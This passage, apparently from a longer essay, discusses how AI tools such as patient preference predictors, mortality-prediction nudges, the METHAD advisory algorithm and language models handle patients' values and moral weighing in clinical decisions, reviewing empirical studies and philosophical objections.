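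IBM has since withdrawn Watson for Oncology, and in 2022 it sold its Watson Health data business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. But other software now raises the same problem. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a test of four language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, as clinical advisers. The researchers add a sentence to a case description stating, for example, that the patient cares more about quality of life than about its length. They then compare the recommendation with the one given when the patient states no preference. Each model must also report whether the patient's values influenced its recommendation. The comparison is a useful check on these reports, since a model could report that the values influenced it and still recommend the same treatment.

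### Twenty-four months or fifteen

Suppose a patient with advanced cancer can have treatment A, which gives people like her 24 months on average, or treatment B, which gives them 15. A is harsher, so quality of life is lower during those months. Health economists often account for this by multiplying time by a quality weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is a state as bad as being dead. The table also includes a third option, neither treatment.

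| Option | Survival (months) | Quality weight | Quality-adjusted survival (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 24 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Treatment B | 15 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Neither | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

Treatment A is best for survival and treatment B for quality-adjusted survival. Software that ranked treatments by quality-adjusted survival would account for more of what patients care about, but its ranking would still depend on value judgements. If the quality weight for A were 0.6, A would rank first with 14.4 quality-adjusted months. The weights usually come from surveys of other people, who may mind A's side effects much more than this patient does.

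She may also have a reason to reject both ways of ranking. Suppose her daughter will finish university in 20 months and she wants to be there. She would choose A for that reason, not because it offers the most time. If the graduation were in 10 months, she might choose B, which would probably let her attend in better health. Multiplying months by a weight treats all months of the same quality as equally valuable, but they aren't equally valuable to her. She needs to know her chance of being alive and well enough to travel in 20 months, rather than her average survival, and her doctor can't know to look for that figure until he asks what she hopes for.

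Another patient might choose neither treatment, although that option comes last on both measures. He may want to spend his remaining months on his farm rather than in a hospital 200 miles away, or he may refuse to spend the savings that his wife will need after his death.

A consequentialist can reply that the weights were wrong for him. If he rated life on A at 0.3 and life on B at 0.5, the totals would be 7.2 and 7.5 months, and having neither treatment would have the highest total, at 8.1. This reply accounts for the farm, because long hospital stays would make his own life worse. It accounts less well for the savings, because he thinks he owes his wife security, and a measure of the quality of his own months does not include that obligation. A wider calculation could include her welfare, but somebody would have to decide how much it should count against his life, and most people would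 think that he should make that decision.

In *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care*, Beil, Proft and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that patients in intensive care seldom care only about whether they survive. They want developers to consider this when choosing what a model should predict.

Software could instead try to predict the patient's choice. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used the answers of people who had had cancer to create 50 synthetic patients, each of whom answered 48 questions. Every question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. According to *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a 2026 conference abstract, GPT-4 can predict average choices of this kind with about 70 percent accuracy when the preferences in its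 data are very similar, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. It is less clear how well the model would predict the choices of people with unusual priorities, such as the farmer, and a doctor can ask a conscious patient what they want.

### When nobody can ask the patient

Many patients are unconscious or confused when doctors need a decision. The bioethicist David Wendler told Stacey Kusterbeck, a medical trade writer, that by some estimates someone other than the patient makes more than 75 percent of end-of-life decisions. An advance directive states which treatments a patient would want, but most people never write one, and a directive often doesn't cover the situation that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*

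When a patient cannot decide for herself, many countries require a relative to try to make the decision she would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard, called substituted judgement, into two steps. The first is the factual question of what she would have chosen in these circumstances if able. The second is the moral claim that doctors ought to do what she would have chosen. An outcome estimate could help only with the factual question.

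Relatives aren't very good at predicting what a patient would choose. In a 2006 review of studies that compared relatives' guesses with patients' answers about imaginary cases, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found that relatives were right 68 percent of the time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes relatives as no more reliable than chance, which is hard to reconcile with that figure if the questions had two possible answers. Many relatives also find the task very distressing, since they may feel that their guess will decide whether someone they love lives or dies.

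### Predicting from other people's answers

Annette Rid and Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their age, sex, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various imaginary situations. A statistical model would then find which characteristics go with which answers. Suppose an 80-year-old widower is in a coma with a small chance of recovery. If 70 percent of similar respondents said they would refuse a ventilator in that condition, the model would estimate a 70 percent chance that he would refuse one.

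Doctors would still need a threshold for acting on the predicted chance that a patient would refuse a ventilator. If letting a man die who wanted to live is four times as bad as keeping a man on a ventilator he would have refused, they should withhold the ventilator only if the chance of refusal is above 80 percent. At 70 percent they should use it, even though the patient would probably have refused.

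Predictions based on group data also risk missing the reasons for a patient's choice. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than White patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of a long history of mistrust. A model trained on such orders could correctly predict that a Black patient would want resuscitation without identifying why. He may value every day of life, or he may fear that the hospital will neglect him once he signs an order, in which case he may mainly want doctors he can trust.

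### Predicting from the patient's own words

Critics objected that a prediction from demographic data ignores the patient's own reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Developers would take a language model already trained on a vast amount of general text and fine-tune it, which means training it further, on a smaller collection from the patient. This might include emails, blog posts, health records and interviews. Doctors or relatives would describe the medical situation to the model and ask what the patient would want.

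In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to the many critics of this proposal. Some doubt that a language model can understand anyone's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that it could still find evidence of them. For example, it might show John's family that in 1990 he wrote to a friend whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to be kept alive like that. The family could then consider whether he meant it and whether he still thought so thirty years later.

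Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, thinks this kind of case shows why nobody needs the model. If John's email exists, his family can read it themselves, with more of its context. If he never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce a plausible answer, but one based at best on what people in general want.

Her first point is persuasive when a single message settles the matter, though somebody has to find it among perhaps 50,000 others. A search tool could find the original email and show it to the family without speaking for John. Her second point may be too quick, because evidence can consist of many weak hints. A man who never mentioned ventilators may have complained for decades about depending on other people, stopped taking pills that made him drowsy and admired a neighbour who refused an operation. A model might combine such hints better than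 a tired son could, but this needs to be tested in experiments.

### The tests so far

The most direct test comes from two of the critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox. They had doubted that a personalised predictor could soon overcome the inconsistency of language models, but they then helped build a predictor using other kinds of machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on information that hospital records would probably contain, and a third on richer information about each person's preferences. Each model predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. All three were more accurate than the people's partners, and the best average accuracy was 70.6 percent.

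That is about as good as the 68 percent in the 2006 review, or slightly better, but the two figures come from different questions. Accuracy also depends on the base rate. If 65 percent of people wanted resuscitation, answering "yes" for everybody would be right 65 percent of the time. The comparison with partners is more informative, because both were predicting the same people's answers. It suggests that a partner who feels certain may be wrong, though it covers only one treatment and people imagining an emergency.

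Language models have done well at predicting other attitudes. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used the interviews to build a simulation of each participant. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85 percent as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. That figure is relative to people's own consistency, so if people repeat 80 percent of their answers, a simulation would match 68 percent. The questions came from a general social survey, and nobody knows whether the result would hold for decisions about ventilators. In April 2026 Earp and colleagues were still working on a prototype of their own proposal and had not formally tested one.

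No predictor can be much more reliable than the preferences it predicts. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their wishes about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to foresee. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) had 15 people train a prototype agent to make such decisions for them by working through five imagined situations, and nine of them revised at least one preference as they did so. One had been willing to accept a good deal of pain and expense, but lowered both settings to the minimum after deciding that resuscitation would be a burden. The study is very small, but it suggests that some people work out what they want only when they face a particular case. If so, someone who never considered the question may have left no preference for a model to predict.

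### Whether a correct guess respects the patient

Many critics think that even a patient preference predictor that was always right would fail to respect patients. The bioethicist Marco Annoni argues that autonomy involves more than getting what one prefers, and Daus (2025), in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, also denies that greater respect follows from more accurate predictions. Starke and Jox think that respecting a patient involves understanding the reasons for her choice, which requires knowing her for a long time.

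Suppose a patient is asleep the night before an operation, and a nurse who knows him well signs the consent form in his name. He would certainly have signed it himself in the morning. The nurse has predicted his choice correctly but has still wronged him, because the decision was his to make. Her prediction also doesn't give the surgeon permission to operate, as his consent would have.

But unlike the man the nurse could have woken, a man in a coma cannot say what he wants, so whoever decides for him has to guess. If his daughter may guess, it is hard to see why she should have to do so without help, particularly when a mistake could mean months of treatment that he would have hated. Earp and colleagues make roughly this reply. They see the predictor's job as narrow, and argue that knowing whether the patient would want treatment helps even if nobody can find out why.

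This seems right as a defence of using the prediction as evidence, but it doesn't support making the prediction binding, because many people care who decides for them as well as what the decision is. A woman may want her husband to choose, knowing that he might get it wrong, because she trusts him and because he will have to live with the result. A model that predicts only her choice of treatment would not account for this. The best remedy is to ask people while they are well whether they would want a predictor used, which data it could use and whether its prediction could override their family's decision. Someone who agreed to this would be making her own choice, much as she would by naming a friend to decide for her. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor optional and leave relatives and doctors responsible for the decision.

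Another difficulty is deciding what the model should predict. In reply to another critic, Earp and colleagues agree that it should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, which may not be the one he would have chosen. They give the example of a man so afraid of needles that he would have refused a drip. They don't think doctors should withhold one because of that fear now that he is unconscious.

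Most people would agree that a model should ignore a man's fear of needles, but other cases are harder. A refusal of chemotherapy might come from terror of hospitals, from a settled view about how to die, or from both. Somebody has to judge whether a refusal expresses the patient's values or only his fears. That judgement is a moral evaluation, and whoever makes it may be tempted to classify an inconvenient refusal as a fear. The change of aim also makes the existing tests less relevant, because they score a model by whether it matches what people say they would choose. A model that correctly ignored the fear of needles would score lower on them.

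Even an optional prediction may be hard for a family to resist. Critics worry that relatives who disagree with it will feel they have to prove their case. Earp and colleagues reply that doctors already expect relatives to give reasons, and that a conflicting prediction might help a son notice that he is asking for more treatment because he can't bear to lose his mother. It could also discourage a son from speaking up when he knows something she never wrote down. Which of these happens more often probably depends on how doctors present the prediction, and nobody has yet studied this with real families.

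### Predictions that start a conversation

Doctors would not have to make many of these guesses if they had talked with patients earlier. In a serious illness conversation, a doctor and patient discuss what the patient understands about her illness and what matters most to her. Most people with cancer die without having one, partly because doctors misjudge how long patients have left and because some think these conversations should happen only at the very end of life.

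Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tried using predictions of death to prompt these talks. A model identified cancer patients at high risk of dying, and the researchers sent those patients' clinicians nudges, which are prompts that leave people free to do as they think best. Every group of clinicians eventually received nudges, but the researchers randomly chose the order in which groups started, so that they could compare groups receiving nudges with groups still waiting.

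*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* reports the later results for 20,506 patients. Clinicians held a serious illness conversation at 13.5 percent of their encounters with high-risk patients, up from 3.4 percent. The share of patients who received systemic therapy, such as chemotherapy, near the end of life fell from 10.4 to 7.5 percent.

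Here the estimate informed people's judgement without replacing it. A doctor used it to decide whom to talk with soon, and the patient could still say that she wanted every treatment available. An error also usually does little harm, since a patient who turns out to have five years left has lost little by discussing her hopes early. But a false prediction of death can be self-fulfilling, so the doctor should treat it only as a reason to talk, and judge separately whether a treatment is still helping.

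The fall in chemotherapy is harder to interpret than the rise in conversations. It is good news if the patients who stopped preferred to be at home, but a rate can't show whether they did. A hospital that aimed for a lower rate would give doctors a reason to steer patients away from chemotherapy. Judging prenatal counsellors by the number of terminations would create a similar incentive to steer people. Researchers could also measure value-congruence here by comparing each patient's stated goals with the care she received.

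The trial also doesn't separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the nudges. A later trial with 4,450 patients, reported in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, tested different nudges. *Proceedings of the 16th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2024) explains that even the clinicians in the comparison group received messages identifying their high-risk patients. Some clinicians also got reports comparing them with their colleagues, and some patients got a short questionnaire before their appointments to prepare them for the conversation. Using both together produced only a marginal improvement. This trial can't show what the predictions achieved either, because every clinician had them, but it does suggest that it is difficult to get doctors to have these conversations even when they know which patients are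 likely to die soon.

### Doctor and patient reasoning together

*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* tries to describe a larger role for the patient than stating preferences for the doctor to enter into the software. Its account of "co-reasoning" draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who took from Kant the idea that people who reason together are "fellow workers". Each tries to see the point of what the others contribute, and none can win simply by having more power. On this view, the patient helps the doctor interpret the software's output, and her questions can improve his reasoning even if she knows no medicine.

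The main practical argument concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when one's own judgement was better. Warning doctors about this bias and making them more accountable have both had little success. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* proposes that patients could help by asking why. A doctor who expects that question has to find a reason of his own, because "the computer recommends it" won't satisfy many people. Studies of accountability give this some support, since people think more carefully when they know they will have to explain themselves but don't know which reasons their listeners will accept. But nobody seems to have tested whether patients' questions reduce automation bias in a clinic, and a frightened patient may trust the computer even more than her doctor does.

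Patients also have information that the software lacks. Some American systems predict a patient's risk of misusing opioids. A man in severe pain may get a high score and tell his doctor that he has never misused a drug. If she lets the score outweigh everything he says, she may leave him in pain and treat him as a liar because of other people's records. But she can't believe every patient, because some people who misuse opioids say the same thing. Co-reasoning requires her to treat his account as evidence, ask about whatever might explain the score, and tell him what still worries her.

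O'Neill also rejects the common idea that doctors should weigh ethical principles against each other, since there is no scale for weighing them. Her example is a doctor whose excellence at obtaining consent doesn't make up for giving poor care. She thinks a good decision has to satisfy several requirements at once, as the solution to a set of equations does. This describes many consultations well, but sometimes no decision can satisfy every requirement. If nobody can explain the most accurate tool, a hospital may have to accept either less accuracy or less explanation. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* concedes that such conflicts remain.

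Co-reasoning can take different forms depending on the patient and the decision, and inviting patients to reason doesn't make them liable for the result. These points are a reply to critics who might call it too demanding, especially for people who are very ill. Co-reasoning can also be brief. The woman choosing between 24 months and 15 might ask her doctor why the software gives life on treatment A a weight of only 0.5. He looks it up and finds that the main reason is numbness in the hands and feet. She has had numb feet from diabetes for ten years and tells him she hardly notices.

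## Whether a machine can weigh moral considerations

The woman with numb feet can correct one number in the software, but she and her doctor still have to weigh a longer life against an easier one, and both against whatever else she cares about. Since at least 2006, researchers have tried to write software that does this weighing. If they succeeded, critics could no longer object that the software only predicts outcomes and leaves out the moral question.

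### Right answers and right reasons

A program can give the same answer as good moral weighing without weighing anything. Suppose a hospital trains a program on old cases in which adult Jehovah's Witnesses refused blood transfusions and doctors respected their wishes. The program learns to advise against a transfusion whenever the record contains the word "Witness", and it is right about every adult who refuses. Then a Witness brings in his six-year-old daughter, who is bleeding after a car crash, and the program advises against a transfusion for her too. A good doctor would treat the girl, because the adults' refusals counted only as informed decisions about their own lives.

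A better program might respond to a patient's age and understanding, and so answer correctly about the girl. Many philosophers would still deny that it weighs moral considerations, since it doesn't care what happens to her or believe that anyone owes her anything. Tests can show whether a program gives good answers in unfamiliar cases, but not whether it acts for moral reasons. Arguments from uncodifiability and the limits of computation are about whether a program can answer well, while arguments from right reasons, personal standing and virtue would apply even if its answers were always right.

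### A rule learned from one ethicist

MedEthEx, a program that Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described in 2006, dealt with a single dilemma. A mentally competent patient refuses a treatment that would help him, and staff must either accept his refusal or try to change his mind. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that a medical ethicist trained the program by rating how strongly the options in each case bore on duties such as respecting autonomy and avoiding harm, and then choosing the option she thought right. The program searched for a rule that explained all her choices. Under the rule it found, staff should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision was less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either harm him or deprive him of a great benefit.

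This method can be used even when the ethicist can't state her own rule, and anyone can read the rule the program finds. But it requires a definite answer for every case, so it can't learn from two ethicists who disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* concludes that MedEthEx only approximates what its trainer would advise. In that respect it is another outcome estimate, and the outcome it predicts is one ethicist's opinion.

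### METHAD

In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe METHAD, an advisory algorithm for many kinds of medical dilemma. They built it on four principles proposed by the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: beneficence (helping the patient), non-maleficence (not harming the patient), respect for autonomy, and justice. Beauchamp and Childress don't rank these principles, so anyone who applies them has to decide which matters most in each case.

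A doctor, alone or with the patient, enters 20 facts about a proposed treatment, including how far it might lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely that is, what harm it might do, and how much risk the patient will accept. A slider records whether he would rather have more time or better health. Other questions cover whether he is an adult, how capable he is of deciding, and how well any advance directive fits the situation. If nobody knows what he would want, the recommendation should depend only on benefits and harms.

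The program is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node stands for something a person can name, such as the patient's capacity or the principle of autonomy. METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 links. Each link has a weight, positive if one node raises another and negative if it lowers it. At every step, a node adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, each multiplied by its weight:

$$x_i(t+1) = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ji}\,x_j(t)\Big)$$

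Here $x_i(t)$ is the value of node $i$ at step $t$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the link from node $j$ to node $i$, and $f$ is an S-shaped function that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. The program repeats the step until the values settle. One node then gives the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

The researchers used a genetic algorithm to set the weights instead of choosing them by hand. They collected 69 cases from published casebooks and paired each with a recommended answer. Where a book gave no answer, the team's ethicists decided what a hospital ethics committee would most likely say. The algorithm repeatedly combined and slightly changed the best weights found so far, to find a set that reproduced these answers. To show which facts mattered, the researchers added copies of cases with a single value altered.

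METHAD agreed with the textbooks and ethicists in 92 percent of the cases used for training and 75 percent of those kept back for testing. In testing, agreement was 27 percent for mental health, but that category had only three cases. In the other categories, it ranged from 60 percent for futile treatment to 92 percent for patients who refused treatment. Any recommendation of 0.5 or more counted as approval, so a 0.55 from METHAD would agree with an ethicist's 1.0, but a 0.45 would disagree with her 0.6.

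Early in training, when competent adults refused treatment that would greatly benefit them, METHAD recommended treating them against their will 0.3 to 0.6 more strongly than the ethicists did. Many of the training cases paired a large benefit and few side effects with a recommendation to treat, and the program had not learned that a refusal could override this. In a simplified version with invented weights, suppose the benefit has its maximum value of 1 and a weight of 4, and only the patient's refusal counts against treatment.

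| Patient who refuses | Output if refusal has a weight of −3 | Output if refusal has a weight of −7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully capable adult (refusal counts as 1) | 0.73 (treat) | 0.05 (don't treat) |
| Adult with impaired capacity (refusal counts as 0.5) | 0.92 (treat) | 0.62 (treat) |

Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding more cases in which autonomy was decisive. In the simplified version, this would push the weight of a refusal from −3 towards −7. Because the benefit can add at most 4, a weight of −7 makes a capable adult's refusal work as a veto. A weighted sum can therefore give the same results as a right to refuse, at least within the range of cases that the inputs can describe.

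*Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (Meier and Hein, 2023) describes METHAD, an advisory system meant to reproduce what ethics committees typically recommend. METHAD therefore predicts verdicts, even though its nodes are named after moral principles. The researchers could correct it because they already knew that doctors shouldn't force a transfusion on a competent adult. Where ethicists disagree, nobody could say whether a surprising recommendation was a mistake or an insight.

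METHAD also leaves out justice. Philosophers disagree about whether fairness in medicine means equal access, the greatest total benefit, free choice or the good of the community, and health systems differ on this too. The developers didn't want to build in one answer, so the program considers each patient separately. If two people needed the last bed in intensive care, it could recommend admitting both.

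### Language models against The Ethicist

METHAD can use only what fits into 20 answers, whereas a language model can process a dilemma as the person facing it would tell it. For *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) used 50 such dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the *New York Times*. They had 900 people rate his advice and GPT-4o's. The participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

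Ordinary readers might miss mistakes that an expert would notice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, therefore included 17 clergy and academics with expertise in ethics, as well as business students and members of the public. They used GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after the model's release. Raters who didn't know the source found GPT-4's advice and the newspaper's about equally useful. When asked to choose, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57 percent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 percent of the time, which could easily be chance.

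Readers may also rate advice more highly because it is well written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this criticism of an earlier experiment that compared ChatGPT-4 with undergraduates. The criticism applies less to Meincke and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate so that style wouldn't determine the results. But all these experiments measure how good advice seems to someone who reads it once. They are evidence that a model can write what a competent adviser might write, but a model could imitate Appiah's conclusions well without reasoning anything like he does.

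### When the wording changes the advice

If a model responds to what matters in a case, irrelevant changes to the question shouldn't change its advice. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested this with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, then ran two more comparisons with new participants. The last comparison used everyday conflicts from an internet forum.

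The models favored inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would help more people. Unlike people, most models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. A model might tell a nurse that she shouldn't report a colleague for stealing painkillers, then tell her that she shouldn't keep quiet about it if she rephrased the question. The abstract of an earlier version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), also reports that the models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good.

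Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The version of Llama 3.1 without this training didn't show them. Maier points out that developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and that such ratings can't reliably reveal these biases. The comparisons with Appiah can't reliably reveal them either, since a reader who sees one answer to one version of a question can't know whether a different wording would have reversed it.

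Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Advice can also change when a company updates its model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Newer models may have lost the biases that Cheung and colleagues found, but a hospital would need to check for them after each update.

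### Testing for moral competence

In 2026 Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* for better tests of moral competence. One co-author, the philosopher Joshua May, explained the roadmap to UAB Reporter (2026). Moral performance means giving morally appropriate answers, while moral competence means giving them because of morally relevant considerations. A model may perform well because its training data included the standard dilemmas and expert comments on them.

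The researchers want tests that use unfamiliar dilemmas and change one detail at a time. If a man lies to his wife, the answer should depend on whether he is hiding an affair or a surprise party, but not on the day of the week. The program that advised against treating the six-year-old would fail such a test if someone changed the patient's age. The researchers would also repeat each question in different formats. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

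Most existing tests also make the task easier than it is in life. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that the vast majority use short scenarios that already highlight what matters. For example, a scenario that begins "A clerk asks a man a humiliating question in public" tells the reader that the question is humiliating, when noticing this is the hardest part of the clerk's job. Such scenarios therefore don't test moral sensitivity, their term for the ability to notice moral considerations among everything else. This is close to what McDowell meant by the perception of saliences.

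In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compared six leading models with members of the public and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the public on the usual kind of scenario, but several did significantly worse when the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details. This suggests that a doctor who summarises a case for a model may do much of the moral evaluation herself, by selecting the relevant facts, before the model gives any advice.

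### Clinical dilemmas

In clinical ethics, it matters both whether a model answers consistently and whether it agrees with other advisers. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) put 60 yes-or-no dilemmas to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B, three times each. Depending on the model, the answer was the same all three times in 85 to 100 percent of cases. On average, any two models agreed in 79 percent of cases. The researchers defined no correct answers, so these figures don't show which model, if any, gave good advice. Half the scenarios were 18 words or shorter, so they contained few details a model could overlook.

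Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tried to measure the weights behind such answers. They had a language model draft dilemmas based on published cases. Physicians then reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited about half of the other 50. In each of those 50, both options are reasonable, but each serves some of Beauchamp and Childress's principles at the expense of others. Every option has a mark for each principle: +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's marks from the first's gives a difference $\Delta$ for each principle. If $p$ is the chance that an adviser picks the first option, the researchers look for the weights $w$ that best fit

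$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_A\Delta_A + w_B\Delta_B + w_N\Delta_N + w_J\Delta_J$$

where the letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Suppose the choice is between holding a suicidal patient against his will and letting him leave, with $\Delta_A = -2$, $\Delta_N = 2$ and the other differences 0. An adviser with weights of 1 for autonomy and 0.5 for non-maleficence would hold him about 27 percent of the time. One with the opposite weights would do so 73 percent of the time.

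The researchers applied this to 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.2, and to 25 American physicians. As a group, the physicians gave autonomy more weight than justice or non-maleficence, and most models' priorities fell within the range of individual physicians' priorities. But in 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 percent of the physicians chose the same option. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half the cases, and how much the models' recommendations varied was almost unrelated to how divided the physicians were.

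Consistency has advantages, since two patients in the same position should usually get the same advice. But a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can now ask another. If both doctors relied on the same model, the second opinion would probably repeat the first. Chandak and colleagues warn that using a single model everywhere would impose its priorities on many patients.

However, their weights describe choices, not how anyone made them. A program that had memorised a thousand committee decisions would also get a set of weights. The marks are debatable too. When eight physicians marked the options afresh, they matched the original marks only 70 percent of the time, though they rarely disagreed about whether an option promoted or violated a principle.

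*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found much less variety. Every model tested on its 208 rare disease cases prioritized justice. When the case left the decision to an individual or a clinical team instead of a committee, the models shifted towards autonomy and beneficence. The role of the decision-maker affected their priorities more than facts about the patient did. Some of this may be reasonable, because committees, unlike a patient's own doctor, often exist to allocate money. But a hospital would want to know that changing "the committee" to "the team" could change the advice about the same patient.

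### Anthropic's constitution

Developers have to give a model some guidance on which considerations matter. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a statement of the character and values it wants them to have. Chandak and colleagues quote its instruction to weigh considerations that include "people's autonomy and right to self-determination" and "individual wellbeing". Anthropic gives no numbers or general formula for weighing them. It sets a few absolute prohibitions but says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, partly because rules can't anticipate every situation.

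Anthropic's constitution is much closer to virtue ethics than METHAD is, and Anscombe, who thought a few kinds of act were always unjust, might have recognised its combination of virtue ethics and absolute prohibitions. But the constitution describes what Anthropic hopes for, and Chandak and colleagues point out that language models sometimes make choices that conflict with their stated values. An ethicist could look up the weight METHAD gives to autonomy against well-being, whereas anyone who wants to know how a language model trades one against the other still has to test it.

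### Reasons, standing and virtue

Writing about autonomous weapons in 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that even if a model passed every such test, its decisions would be defective in one respect, because it wouldn't make them for the right reasons. They imagine a man who hates an ethnic group and joins a just war so that he can kill its members legally. Even if he attacks only legitimate targets, most people would be troubled by sending him. They think that acting for a reason requires having beliefs and desires, or at least taking some fact to count in favour of an action, and that machines are capable of neither.

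The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the soldier has terrible reasons and the machine, on their own account, has none. People don't object to a smoke alarm because it doesn't care about the people it protects. Some of the unease about the soldier is also a worry about his future decisions when nobody is watching. Some philosophers think that acting for a reason is mostly a matter of responding reliably to the right facts across many different cases. By that standard, a model that passed demanding tests of competence would come close to acting for reasons. Others think that reasons require consciousness or concern, and no behavioural test is likely to persuade them that a machine has reasons.

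In *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021), Robert Sparrow argues that machines lack the authority a person can have when giving moral advice. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he holds that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, who can't delegate it as she might a calculation. The force of a moral claim also depends partly on the life of the person making it. If a woman who nursed her own husband through dementia tells a friend that it's all right to put his wife in a home, her words have a weight that the same sentence on a screen would lack. Unlike a machine, she has to live with having said it and may feel remorse if she was wrong.

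Sparrow's account of moral authority describes advice between friends very well. It is less convincing about advice in general, because readers of Appiah's column, The Ethicist, know little about how he lives and can still assess his arguments. In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues found that 72.6 percent of choices favoured a human expert when participants had seen only the dilemma. The figure was 53.2 percent among participants who also read both pieces of advice and knew the source of each. This suggests that many people judge advice more by its content once they have read it. It doesn't refute Sparrow, whose claim is about what gives advice moral authority, not what people will accept.

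Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp (2022) argue that artificial intelligence can behave as a virtuous person would but can't be virtuous. On their Aristotelian account, virtue means doing the right things, with the right feelings, in the right way, and they conclude that AI does none of these. They think it fails even the first because Aristotle counted an act as virtuous only if the person knew what she was doing and chose the act for its own sake.

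Someone can accept that software lacks a virtue and still want to use it, because how much the lack matters depends on the job. A patient deciding whether to stop chemotherapy may need a doctor who feels the seriousness of the decision. A committee checking whether it has forgotten an argument may need only a good list of arguments, which a textbook could also provide.

### The limits of computation

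Stenseke's argument is about answers. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, because the problems that moral theories set would take too long to solve exactly, and some have no general method of solution. Faster computers help less than one might expect. A computer that compared a billion packages of family services every second would get through all the combinations of 50 services in 13 days, but with 60 services it would need about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years, which is right for one package per second.)

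Stenseke suggests that the same limits could also constrain human moral thinking, and nobody expects a social worker to consider every possible package before she helps a family. The argument therefore rules out a machine that always finds the best answer, but not one that finds good answers more often than the social worker does. It also counts against letting software make decisions without appeal on the grounds that it has calculated the right thing to do.

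### When a person makes the decision

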